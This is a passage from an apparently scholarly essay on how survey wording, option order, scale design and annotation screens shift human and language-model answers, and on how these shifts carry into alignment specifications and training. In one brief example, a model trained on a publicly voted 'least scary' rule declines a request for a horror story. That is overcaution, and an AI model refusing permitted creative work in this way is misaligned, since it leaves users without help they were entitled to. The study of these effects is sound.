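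### Aligning with a value that has blurred edges

Even if some people have no settled view on some trade-offs, there can still be something to align with. An alignment target can contain a range, for example that five extra years of life shouldn't outweigh having a dependent child, that 20 should, and that anything in between is open. It can also include a rule that the system refers open cases to a doctor or a committee.

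Even in the open cases, someone must receive the kidney. That decision needs a justification other than "this is what people want", and a survey that forces a choice conceals this need. Boerstler and colleagues add that the choice matters to the patients even if the person choosing is indifferent between them. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that in close cases a single answer is weak evidence of what a person values and its apparent precision comes partly from the question.

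Zaller and Feldman have a different answer to the worry, which is to look at the whole public instead of individuals. If 55% approve of a president, they take this to mean that 55% are positive on balance, even though the people who make up the 55% will change from one poll to the next. This works for random wavering. Suppose 60% of people lean towards patient A and everyone departs from their leaning 14% of the time. The survey will then show

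$$0.60 \times 0.86 + 0.40 \times 0.14 \approx 57\%$$

for A, which is slightly too low but on the correct side. The majority can reverse only if one camp wavers more than the other. Averaging doesn't help against a wording effect, however, because the wording tends to move people in the same direction, and a larger sample only measures the shifted result more precisely.

### Considered judgement as the target

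A more ambitious reply is that the right target is what people would think after reflection, so inconsistency in their quick answers is irrelevant. This is partly a claim about authority, since a considered judgement may deserve more weight than a first reaction even if the person didn't hold it before they started thinking.

The reply also assumes that reflection settles people's views, and the evidence for that is mixed. Zaller and Feldman predicted that people would answer more reliably if they were made to stop and think first, because they would draw on more considerations. Of the 17 predictions they listed, this was the only one they marked as not confirmed. Telling philosophers to pause and reflect also did not reduce order effects.

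The casino reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. This shows that people can learn to be consistent, but not that their final preference was the one they started with. There is also no market that penalises people for inconsistent views about who should get a kidney.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, using two of the pairs on which Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change them. Four changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered while they were explaining their reasons. One of these had said that a patient's expected working hours should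 be irrelevant, then started to treat them as a sign of quality of life. This change looks like an improvement, since the participant had found a reason they could defend. But each participant was interviewed only once, and someone who found a new reason by talking for an hour might find another the next day.

A stronger test would give people different wordings of a question and check whether their views converge after reflection. If people who first read "forbid" and people who first read "allow" reached the same view after hearing the same arguments, a developer would have a target that didn't depend on the verb. If their views still differed, reflection would be another procedure that shapes the answer. The forbid/allow experiments on persuasion give some reason to expect that their views would still differ, because the verb affected how people judged the arguments.

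## How a shifted answer becomes a shifted specification

A developer who has surveyed people must turn their answers into weights, written principles or training examples. Depending on the method of conversion, a ten-point shift caused by question wording may leave the system unchanged or reverse a decision.

### Choices turned into weights

In the Bradley–Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues fitted to choices between kidney patients, the ratio of two options' scores equals the odds that people choose one over the other. The logarithm of those odds measures how strongly people prefer option *a* to option *b*:

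$$w = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \ln\frac{P(a)}{1 - P(a)}$$

Suppose that 60% of people choose patient *a* in one survey format and 70% in another. The weight is $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$ in the first format and $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$ in the second, so a ten-point increase in support roughly doubles it. The same increase adds more to the weight near the end of the scale, where going from 85% to 95% raises it from 1.73 to 2.94.

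Whether this matters depends on how the system uses the scores. With the score of *a* fixed at 1.00, *b* scores 0.67 in the first format and 0.43 in the second. An algorithm that maximises the total score of the patients it saves might have to choose between one patient like *a* and two like *b*. It would save the two under the first set of scores (1.33 against 1.00) and the one under the second (1.00 against 0.86). The format changes the decision even though most people prefer *a* in both.

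Freedman and colleagues designed their algorithm so that this couldn't happen. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the matchings that achieve that number, it then finds the one with the highest total score. It never uses the scores to choose between one patient and two, because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes.

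The researchers also tested whether the size of the scores mattered. They replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The matches barely changed. So in this system, a format effect matters only if it changes the order of two kinds of patient.

A change in question wording could reverse the ranking in two places. The published scores imply that about 60% of choices would favour a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker, whether both were otherwise healthy or both had had skin cancer. Wording that made drinking sound more blameworthy would reverse either order if it shifted support by slightly more than ten percentage points. The reversal would mainly affect patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O, because the scores made little difference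 to other patients' chances.

Half of the participants saw the two patients in reversed positions on the screen, so any habit of choosing the upper one should cancel out in the average. But everyone read the same descriptions, such as "5 alcoholic drinks per day", and any reaction to those is still in the scores. The choice of attributes also depended on a cut-off. In the preliminary survey, 44 people mentioned general health and 18 mentioned dependents. The researchers included general health and dropped dependents, which therefore had no weight.

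### Votes turned into principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* was a project of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project. It used a cut-off throughout. Huang and colleagues ran the vote on the online platform Polis, starting with 21 statements of their own, and participants submitted 1,127 more. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275.

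To find statements with support across political or other divides, the software sorted participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, which produced two groups. It then multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles. They had not set a minimum score in advance, and the cut-off fell at 0.723. For comparison, a statement that 85% of each group supports scores 0.72.

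The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements were close to the cutoff. If both groups agreed equally, the median statement had 83.7% support in each and needed 85.0% to become a principle. A wording effect of less than two points could therefore have decided whether it was included.

Consider a hypothetical proposal that gets 83.5% agreement in both groups with one wording and 86% with another. This 2.5-point difference is about the size of the error that acquiescence would cause in the better of the samples tested by Cruz and colleagues. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives scores of 0.70 and 0.74, a difference of four points. If the cut-off falls between those scores, the proposal becomes a principle with the second wording and is excluded with the first. With five opinion groups instead of two, the scores would differ by six points.

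Because the researchers wanted a fixed number of ideas, only a bias that helped some statements more than others would have changed which ones got in. A tendency to agree with everything would have raised the cut-off along with the scores and left the list much the same. If they had set a minimum score in advance instead, that tendency would have let in more principles.

The "pass" option probably helped some statements more than others. The score counts only "agree" votes, so a pass lowers it as much as a "disagree" does. A clear statement with 88% agreement and 12% disagreement scores higher than an obscure one with 83% agreement, 7% disagreement and 10% passes, even though fewer people disagree with the obscure one.

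Chance also affected which statements were included. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 140 per remaining statement. With so few votes, sampling error alone could move a statement's agreement by about six points, more than most of the wording effects discussed here. But sampling error is random, while a wording effect can favour the same type of statement every time.

Huang and colleagues report no split-ballot test of wording. They say that after the vote they merged near-duplicate statements, such as "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". They published the voting data, so comparing support for such pairs would provide a rough test.

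The wording changed again after people had voted. In Constitutional AI, the training method used, a model compares two replies according to a written principle, and its judgements become training data. Huang and colleagues therefore had to rewrite rules about behaviour as instructions for comparing replies. A proposal that the AI should never sexually harass users became an instruction, which nobody had voted on, to choose the reply "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced an absolute ban with a ranking of two replies based on how users would see them.

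The public list included an ambiguous instruction to choose the "least scary" reply. In one published exchange, the researchers asked for a very scary story about death. The model trained on the public list declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. People who voted for this rule may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten its users, without meaning to ban horror fiction.

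The two models differed only in their principles, about half of which covered the same ideas. They did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Replacing half of the ideas can evidently change behaviour, but the effect of adding or removing a single principle is less clear. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that earlier work had not examined how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

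### Rankings compared with a rulebook

In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, each participant ranked replies to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI never showed participants the rules they were helping to revise. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the rules in the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

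Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the largest disagreements and drafted changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected. There was no numerical threshold for changing a rule. Human review can catch a proposal that rests on an odd prompt, but the largest disagreements are also more likely to be ones that error has inflated. Suppose people agree with the rules equally often on two topics, but the sample replies for one topic happen to include an unusually appealing reply that breaks the rules. The rules on that topic will seem more in need of change.

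OpenAI doesn't report testing different wordings or formats. It acknowledges that participants judged prompts in isolation, for example ranking replies to requests for erotica without considering children's safety. It also acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with them. It says that finding out whether people want a general rule would require asking them about the rule and its effects.

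*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor project, run by OpenAI, that collected two kinds of answer from the same people. Participants ranked the replies to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers used these ratings to score each reply, and the resulting order agreed with the crowd's ranking on 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In a follow-up with new replies and 982 participants, agreement was 75%, but the replies differed in other ways too, so the two figures aren't comparable.

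Format accounts for only part of the 39% disagreement, because the scores also depend on judgements about whether a reply meets each criterion. Still, training a model on the ratings would sometimes reward a different reply than training it on the rankings.

The formula for the score also gives the researchers' own wording an advantage. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore scores twice as high as one with a single rater and the same average. Each criterion written by a participant had only one rater, its author, because nobody else saw it.

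Some criteria with positive average ratings contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the average rating was positive both for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and for including relevant Islamic context. Different people may have rated the two criteria, or people may approve of most criteria they read. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version of the data with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which omits both of these.

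### The screen in front of the annotator

Much training data comes from annotators, people who label examples or compare a model's replies. The screen they work on is in effect a short questionnaire that they fill in many times. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups read the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet in each group.

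| How the screen asked | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

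The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs fewer clicks. When annotators worked through all the tweets twice, they were less likely to use whichever label came second, possibly because they were tired. An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues found a larger order effect, with annotators labelling 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

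Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on each set of labels. For offensive language, the four models trained on two-step labels agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but less with the single-screen model, at 0.68 to 0.75. The gap was smaller in the human labels, where agreement was about 0.70 to 0.74 among the two-step screens and 0.63 to 0.66 between them and the single screen. Training apparently averaged out much of the annotators' individual noise but kept the effect of the screen design.

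For hate speech, no screen's labels produced a model that differed so clearly from the others. Models also did no better on labels from their own screen than on labels from other screens, which is some evidence that the models did not each learn a distinct standard.

Annotators who judge chatbot replies may rate each reply on a scale or choose between two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same replies. They inferred preferences from the ratings, so a reply rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons in 58% of 500 human judgements and 59.4% of 42,000 judgements by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

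Those figures overstate the effect of the format because they include every case in which one method gave a tie and the other didn't. People also disagreed with one another within a single format. On direct comparisons, a fourth person matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side had called a tie. But part of the difference seems systematic. Human annotators gave higher ratings to replies packed with information, yet preferred accurate ones when comparing two side by side.

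The researchers also trained a reward model, which predicts how much a judge would like a reply, on each kind of data and used it to pick the best of several replies. When people compared replies directly, the system built on comparisons improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one built on ratings by 5.3. When people rated replies, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer would therefore see a clear winner when evaluating the systems by comparison, but almost no difference when using ratings. However, both systems learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements because there was too little human data for training.

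In these studies, nobody knew what the annotators really valued. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by teaching every participant the goal of a delivery game. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) Players lost a point for each move and gained points for coins and 50 for reaching the destination. They then saw two short stretches of driving and said which was better.

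People can sensibly answer by adding up the points earned during each stretch of driving, or by judging how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving. A detour to collect a coin can do better on the first measure and worse on the second. The researchers showed about 40 people the points earned, another 40 or so the shortfall, and a control group neither. They didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices moved towards the measure they were shown.

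Each RLHF algorithm assumes that people judge in a particular way. When the number on the screen matched that assumption, the algorithm more often learned a goal that led to near-optimal driving. Training people to use one of the criteria also changed their choices, but it improved the learned goal less consistently. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others.

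Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the choices differed because people applied the same goal in different ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their method as a way to get better data, and they can check that the data are better because the game's goal is known. A developer asking about moral values has no such check, and the method could just as easily move answers away from what people care about.

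### Training a model on survey answers

A developer can also skip the intermediate steps and train a language model to give particular answers to a value survey. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this with 594 statements expressing the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, among them security, achievement, benevolence and conformity. The researchers first had three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rate the statements from 1 to 6. Then, for each value, they trained a copy of each model to rate that value's statements 1 and leave its other ratings unchanged.

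The training worked on the survey itself. On statements the models hadn't seen, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

Nie and colleagues tested whether the change carried over to behaviour using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Someone who refuses to lend a friend money, for example, might be in the right if financial security matters a lot and in the wrong if it matters little. The researchers measured how far each model's verdict probabilities moved in the expected direction. The average shifts in the three models were equivalent to moving about 3, 5 and 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite.

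The result depended heavily on the value. Training against security, achievement, self-direction, benevolence and universalism moved the verdicts as expected in all three models. Training against conformity didn't do so in any of them, even though it had lowered the models' survey ratings for conformity. In a text-based game, models trained to care less about achievement scored fewer points, as expected, but training against power had mixed effects.

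Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the conformity statements, which were mostly about following or respecting rules. They had GPT-4o rewrite these statements to describe actions instead, and rewrite the statements for three other values the opposite way. The training ratings still pointed in the same direction. With the new wording, training against conformity moved verdicts slightly in the expected direction in all three models. For the other values, the effect shrank in every case and sometimes reversed. On their scale, where 20 means moving 10 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite, the effect for universalism in the Qwen3 model went from 14.6 to −11.8.

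But the rewritten statements didn't always mean the same thing as the originals. "Establishing my own goals in education" became "Clear personal goals in education", which leaves it less clear who chose the goals, so some of the change may come from teaching a different value. The researchers also relied on GPT-4o to label which value each post involved and which verdict it favoured, though two human annotators found these labels mostly reasonable. Choosing between fixed verdicts is also very different from giving advice in conversation. Still, a developer's specification would be incomplete if it contained only "low on universalism", because the effect of that description depended on the sentences used to teach it.

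### Which errors cancel

A larger sample reduces random error but not the effect of wording. If the wording shifts the share choosing an option by $b$, the typical error in that share is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

where $P$ is the share the survey would find on average and $n$ the number of people. With a shift of ten points and opinion at 60%, the typical error is 11.1 points for 100 people and 10.0 for 10,000.

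Even random errors don't fully cancel when answers become weights. Suppose 90% of people prefer patient *a*, but everyone accidentally gives the opposite answer one time in ten. The survey will record $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ for *a*, and the weight will fall from 2.20 to 1.52, however many people take part. If errors are equally common on every pair, they pull all weights towards zero but leave each majority in place. This does little harm in a system that uses only the order of the options, like the kidney algorithm, but more in one that adds up their scores.

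Errors can also build up when a survey uses active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers in order to learn a person's preferences from fewer questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this method on simulated people whose preferences they knew. It still beat random questions when people wavered only between closely matched options. But when people's preferences changed drastically and the options had many features, it did no better and sometimes worse, because it relied on answers that no longer applied.

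## Option position, labels and scale length in the answers of language models

The layout of a question changes language models' answers as well as annotators', even though models don't get tired or skim a screen. A model's answer to a multiple-choice item can depend on the letter beside an option, the option's place in the list and the number of points on the scale.

### When a preference for a letter looks like an opinion

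When researchers read a model's answer from the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on, the letters can affect the result. The model may assign extra probability to "A" because it often follows such lists in the training text, or because it is a common English word. This is one source of position bias, a language model's tendency to pick an option because of its place or label.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the two influences multiply:

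$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \text{content odds} \times \text{letter odds}$$

The table applies this to three invented models that answer yes or no when asked whether an AI assistant should alert a doctor if a user describes dangerous symptoms.

| Model | Content odds, yes to no | Letter odds, A to B | Says yes when "yes" is A | Says yes when "yes" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
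| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 1 | 80% | 6% | 43% |

A researcher who always puts "yes" first would conclude that all three models favour alerting a doctor equally strongly. Reversing the options shows that only the first model favours it, while the second has no leaning and the third leans towards "no".

Position bias matters most when the content odds are close to even. Letter odds of 4 to 1 can move an answer's probability from 50% to 80% or 20%, depending on the order of the options, but a model with content odds of 1,000 to 1 will give the same answer more than 99% of the time in either order. Questions about values often have no right answer that would push the content odds that far.

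### Census questions put to 43 models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested how much of a model's survey answer comes from the layout. Their 43 models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 110 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and also included GPT-4. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were further trained to follow instructions. They used 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

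They first kept the options in their original order and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the $k$ options, using normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. A 95% to 5% split between two options scores 0.29. Among people, entropy varies widely between questions. Their answers are almost evenly split on sex, but most people say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Each model's entropy, however, was similar from one question to the next. Larger models spread probability more evenly across the options, whatever the question was about.

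To find out why, the researchers put the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models) while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They defined a model's A-bias as

$$P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

averaged over all the orders. A model that responded only to content would score zero, because each option is A equally often. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in models trained to follow instructions as in base models.

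Averaging over the orders also gives an adjusted answer to each question. In the researchers' illustration, a model answering the question about giving birth assigns a probability of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B when A is "yes", and 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B when A is "no". When the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, "yes" gets 88% in the first order and 16% in the second. The adjusted answer is the average, 52% "yes".

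For base models, adjusted answers were nearly uniform on every question and at every size. The trend towards more even answers in larger models disappeared, so it had come mostly from position bias. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions but were still more even than people's. Every model's answers were closer on average to a uniform distribution than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

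Averaging over the two orders may produce part of this uniformity. In the formula above, a model with content odds of 4 to 1 and letter odds of 100 to 1 would answer yes 99.8% of the time in one order and 3.8% in the other. The average is 52%, although the content alone would give 80%. Averaging can therefore hide a real leaning in the small models with the strongest A-bias. It explains the uniformity less convincingly in the larger models, where the bias was weaker.

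### Resembling whichever group is most divided

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that studies of whose opinions a model represents can be misleading. If a model's answers are close to uniform, it will seem most aligned with whichever group's answers happen to be closest to uniform.

Suppose a model is split 50/50 on a yes/no question. On the alignment measure of Santurkar and colleagues, the model would get the same scores as a coin flip, which are 0.95 with a group that is 55% in favour or 55% against, and 0.60 with a group that is 90% in favour.

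The researchers found this pattern in the census data and then in two collections of opinion questions, about 1,500 from Pew's US panel and about 2,300 from international surveys. It explains some earlier findings. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that models reflected the over-65s and widowed people poorly. The groups most aligned with base models had the answers closest to uniform among income, political and religious groups, and the over-65s and widowed people had the answers furthest from uniform among age groups and marital statuses.

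Three instruction-trained models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3) departed from the pattern when the options stayed in their original order, but fitted it after adjustment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suspect that an earlier finding, that training on human feedback moves models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, could be an artefact of position bias.

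The census items alone would be weak evidence for this conclusion. They ask about "this person" without describing anyone, so an even split could be a reasonable way to express ignorance. The opinion surveys largely avoid this problem. But an alignment score averaged over 1,500 questions can track how evenly a group's answers are spread, even if the model strongly favors one answer on some questions. The result casts more doubt on rankings of groups than on claims about a model's answer to a particular question. The models are also from an earlier generation, and the newest dates from the first half of 2024.

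### The letter or the place in the list

Models still tended to choose the letter A when researchers moved it to other places in the list, which suggests that the label is a cause. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work in which the label mattered more than the position. If so, changing the labels should shift the preference, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) notes.

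Labels can't fully explain the bias, however. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. On one benchmark, a weaker model tended to choose earlier options but didn't choose "A" more often than expected, so counting "A" answers would have missed the bias. Removing the letters may even increase the bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and placed the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. This is only a hint about surveys, because writing a question is a different task from answering one.

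### Reversing the scale

The options on a scale such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" have to stay in sequence, but the scale can run in either direction. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They had it answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten kinds of people, such as a German or a political conservative, and sampled each answer 500 times. They reversed the scale for a random half of the samples, then converted all answers back to the original direction, on a range from 0 to 1.

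The averages for the ten personas were between 0.44 and about 0.50 with the original scale and between 0.25 and 0.27 with the reversed one. They would match if the scale's direction made no difference. The typical gap of about 0.20 equals 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and its direction is consistent with a tendency to choose options later in the list. Versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on posts from each group showed gaps of 0.13 to 0.30, so Williams and colleagues attribute the effect to the underlying model and suggest that the model's small size is one reason.

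With the original scale, the liberal persona averaged 0.48 and the conservative persona 0.44. Reversing the scale moved the average about five times as much as changing the persona's politics. This comparison exaggerates the importance of scale direction, because liberals score higher than conservatives on some questions and lower on others, and these differences partly cancel in the average. Reversing the scale tends to shift scores on every question the same way, so there is less cancellation.

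### Order, length and polarity in one experiment

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) while varying several features of the answer format at once. The models answered 360 questions from a benchmark of social stereotypes and 158 opinion questions about gender from Pew surveys.

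A typical benchmark question describes a boy and a girl talking to their maths teacher and asks who is bad at maths. The options are the boy, the girl and "undetermined". When the description doesn't settle the matter, "undetermined" is correct, and the bias score is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{stereotype balance}$$

where the balance runs from −1, if every wrong answer goes against the stereotype, to +1, if every wrong answer follows it. The order of the options can change either factor. For questions that used words like "man" and "woman" instead of names, Mistral's score was 7.4% when the options ran undetermined, male, female, and 30.7% when they ran male, undetermined, female. Order alone thus made the model look four times as biased.

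No order of the answer options was best for all three models. Across all the ambiguous questions, Mistral was correct 83% of the time when "undetermined" came first but only 52% when it came in the middle, after the female option. Llama was also most accurate with "undetermined" first, while Gemma did slightly better with it last.

The researchers then turned the options into statements, such as "The boy is bad at math", for the models to rate on scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 points. They also varied whether the highest number stood for agreement or disagreement (polarity). The number of points affected the distribution of answers more than polarity did. On the opinion questions, results from two-point scales were much further from people's answers than results from the longer scales, which were similar to one another. Polarity rarely made a significant difference.

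On the stereotype questions, accuracy fell as scales got longer, but the scoring explains at least some of this. Merzlyakova and colleagues counted a rating in the middle of the scale as "undetermined". A model choosing numbers at random would pick one of the two middle points on a four-point scale half the time, but the single midpoint on a nine-point scale only 11% of the time. Neither scale length nor polarity changed the bias scores consistently. These scores could also be misleading, because opposite answers cancelled out. Gemma's average on ambiguous questions was almost zero, yet 24% of its ratings expressed strong agreement with the stereotype.

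On the opinion questions, Mistral was closest to people's answers when it chose from a list and furthest from them when it rated statements. The reverse was true of Gemma. But the rating method converts a model's average agreement with each option into a share of the total, which tends to flatten the distribution. If a model agreed equally with every option, the resulting distribution would be uniform, and the deflationary argument about uniform answers would apply again. So a close match between a model's ratings and people's answers does not necessarily mean that the model has represented their opinions well.

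### Reading a letter, restricting the output or classifying free text

All these effects also depend on how the researcher gets an answer out of the model. The table covers five of the eight procedures that Ahnert and colleagues compared and shows how consistent each procedure's answers were across changes in option order and labels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Procedure | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
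|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first token's probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Read them after the model is limited to valid options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Make the model output one valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Make it write reasoning, then one valid option | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Let it write freely, then classify the text | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Larger models were much more consistent under every procedure except the first. A likely reason for the exception is that models trained for conversation often start with words such as "My answer is". If a model gives "My" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.02 and "B" 0.01, and the researcher keeps only the letters, A gets 67%, even though the two letters together had only 3% of the probability. Ahnert and colleagues added "My answer is" to the prompt, which should help, but agreement in the largest models was still only 0.32.

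Restricting the output and classifying free text were about equally consistent in the largest models, but restricting the output took far less computing time. It also matched individual people's answers better than reading the first token did, and the difference was clear on three of the four surveys. Written reasoning did not reliably improve the match. The best way to predict how a whole group would split was to have the model state a percentage for every option.

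In this experiment the models predicted the answers of people whose party and ideology they often knew, which makes many answers easy. A question about a model's own values offers no such clues, so agreement could well be lower. (Whether free text is a better guide to a model's values is a separate question.)

The table also complicates comparisons between old and new models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues read letter probabilities, whereas researchers testing recent commercial models usually read written answers. Newer models may look less biased partly because using written answers produces less bias.

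### What has changed in newer models

Position bias has nearly disappeared from the best models on questions with a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally accurate in both orders. Shuffling changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, which suggests unstable guessing more than a preference for a position.

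Questions without a right answer are a harder test of position bias, because a model may find the options about equally appealing. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They randomized the order of the options and collected about 380,000 written answers. In crisis scenarios with five options, models chose each position 17% to 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without position bias. In arms-control scenarios, which had two options, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant position bias. The other seven models chose the second option more often than the first, including Llama 4 Maverick, which chose it 65% of the time.

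Jensen and colleagues don't consider these differences a major concern. That seems fair for most of the models but generous to Llama. If position decided a fraction $f$ of its answers and content decided the rest, the second option's share would be

$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.65$$

which gives $f = 0.30$. Nearly a third of its answers on arms control would then depend on which option came second. When the question was whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, almost every answer from every model was no, and position made no difference.

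Newer models don't all favour the same option position either. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in six models. The main exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly and the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. In November 2026, *Selecting or Solving?* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol no longer chose the first option too often on one video benchmark. It concluded that position bias in frontier models had shrunk but not disappeared.

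A stable overall result can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options on a test of social bias so that "unknown" appeared in each position. With a single order, the measured share of questions the model declined to answer would have been off by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the order determined whether it declined. This may not matter when comparing overall scores, but a developer who wants to know a model's answer to one question could get a different answer if the options were reordered.

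There is less evidence on scales for large models. The two experiments that measured how far a reversed or longer scale moves the answers used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Ahnert and colleagues also reversed a five-point scale, on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their agreement figures above combine results from that scale with results from three election surveys. Larger models handle shuffled lists better, so they are plausibly also less sensitive to the direction of a scale. This is little evidence about the effect of the number of points, because a model with no position bias could still answer a two-point question differently from a five-point one, as people do.

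## Whether language models share human response biases

Reordering the options or changing the scale can shift a model's answers much as it shifts people's, but the resemblance may be superficial. If models had the same biases as people, researchers could test a questionnaire on a model before giving it to the public, and remedies developed for human respondents would probably work on models too. Neither conclusion follows if models simply react to any change in the prompt.

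### A test with two conditions

A model shares a human response bias if its answers shift in the same direction as people's when a change to the question affects people, and stay the same when a change, such as a typo, doesn't affect people. The second condition excludes models whose answers shift with any change to the question and sometimes move in the same direction as people's by chance.

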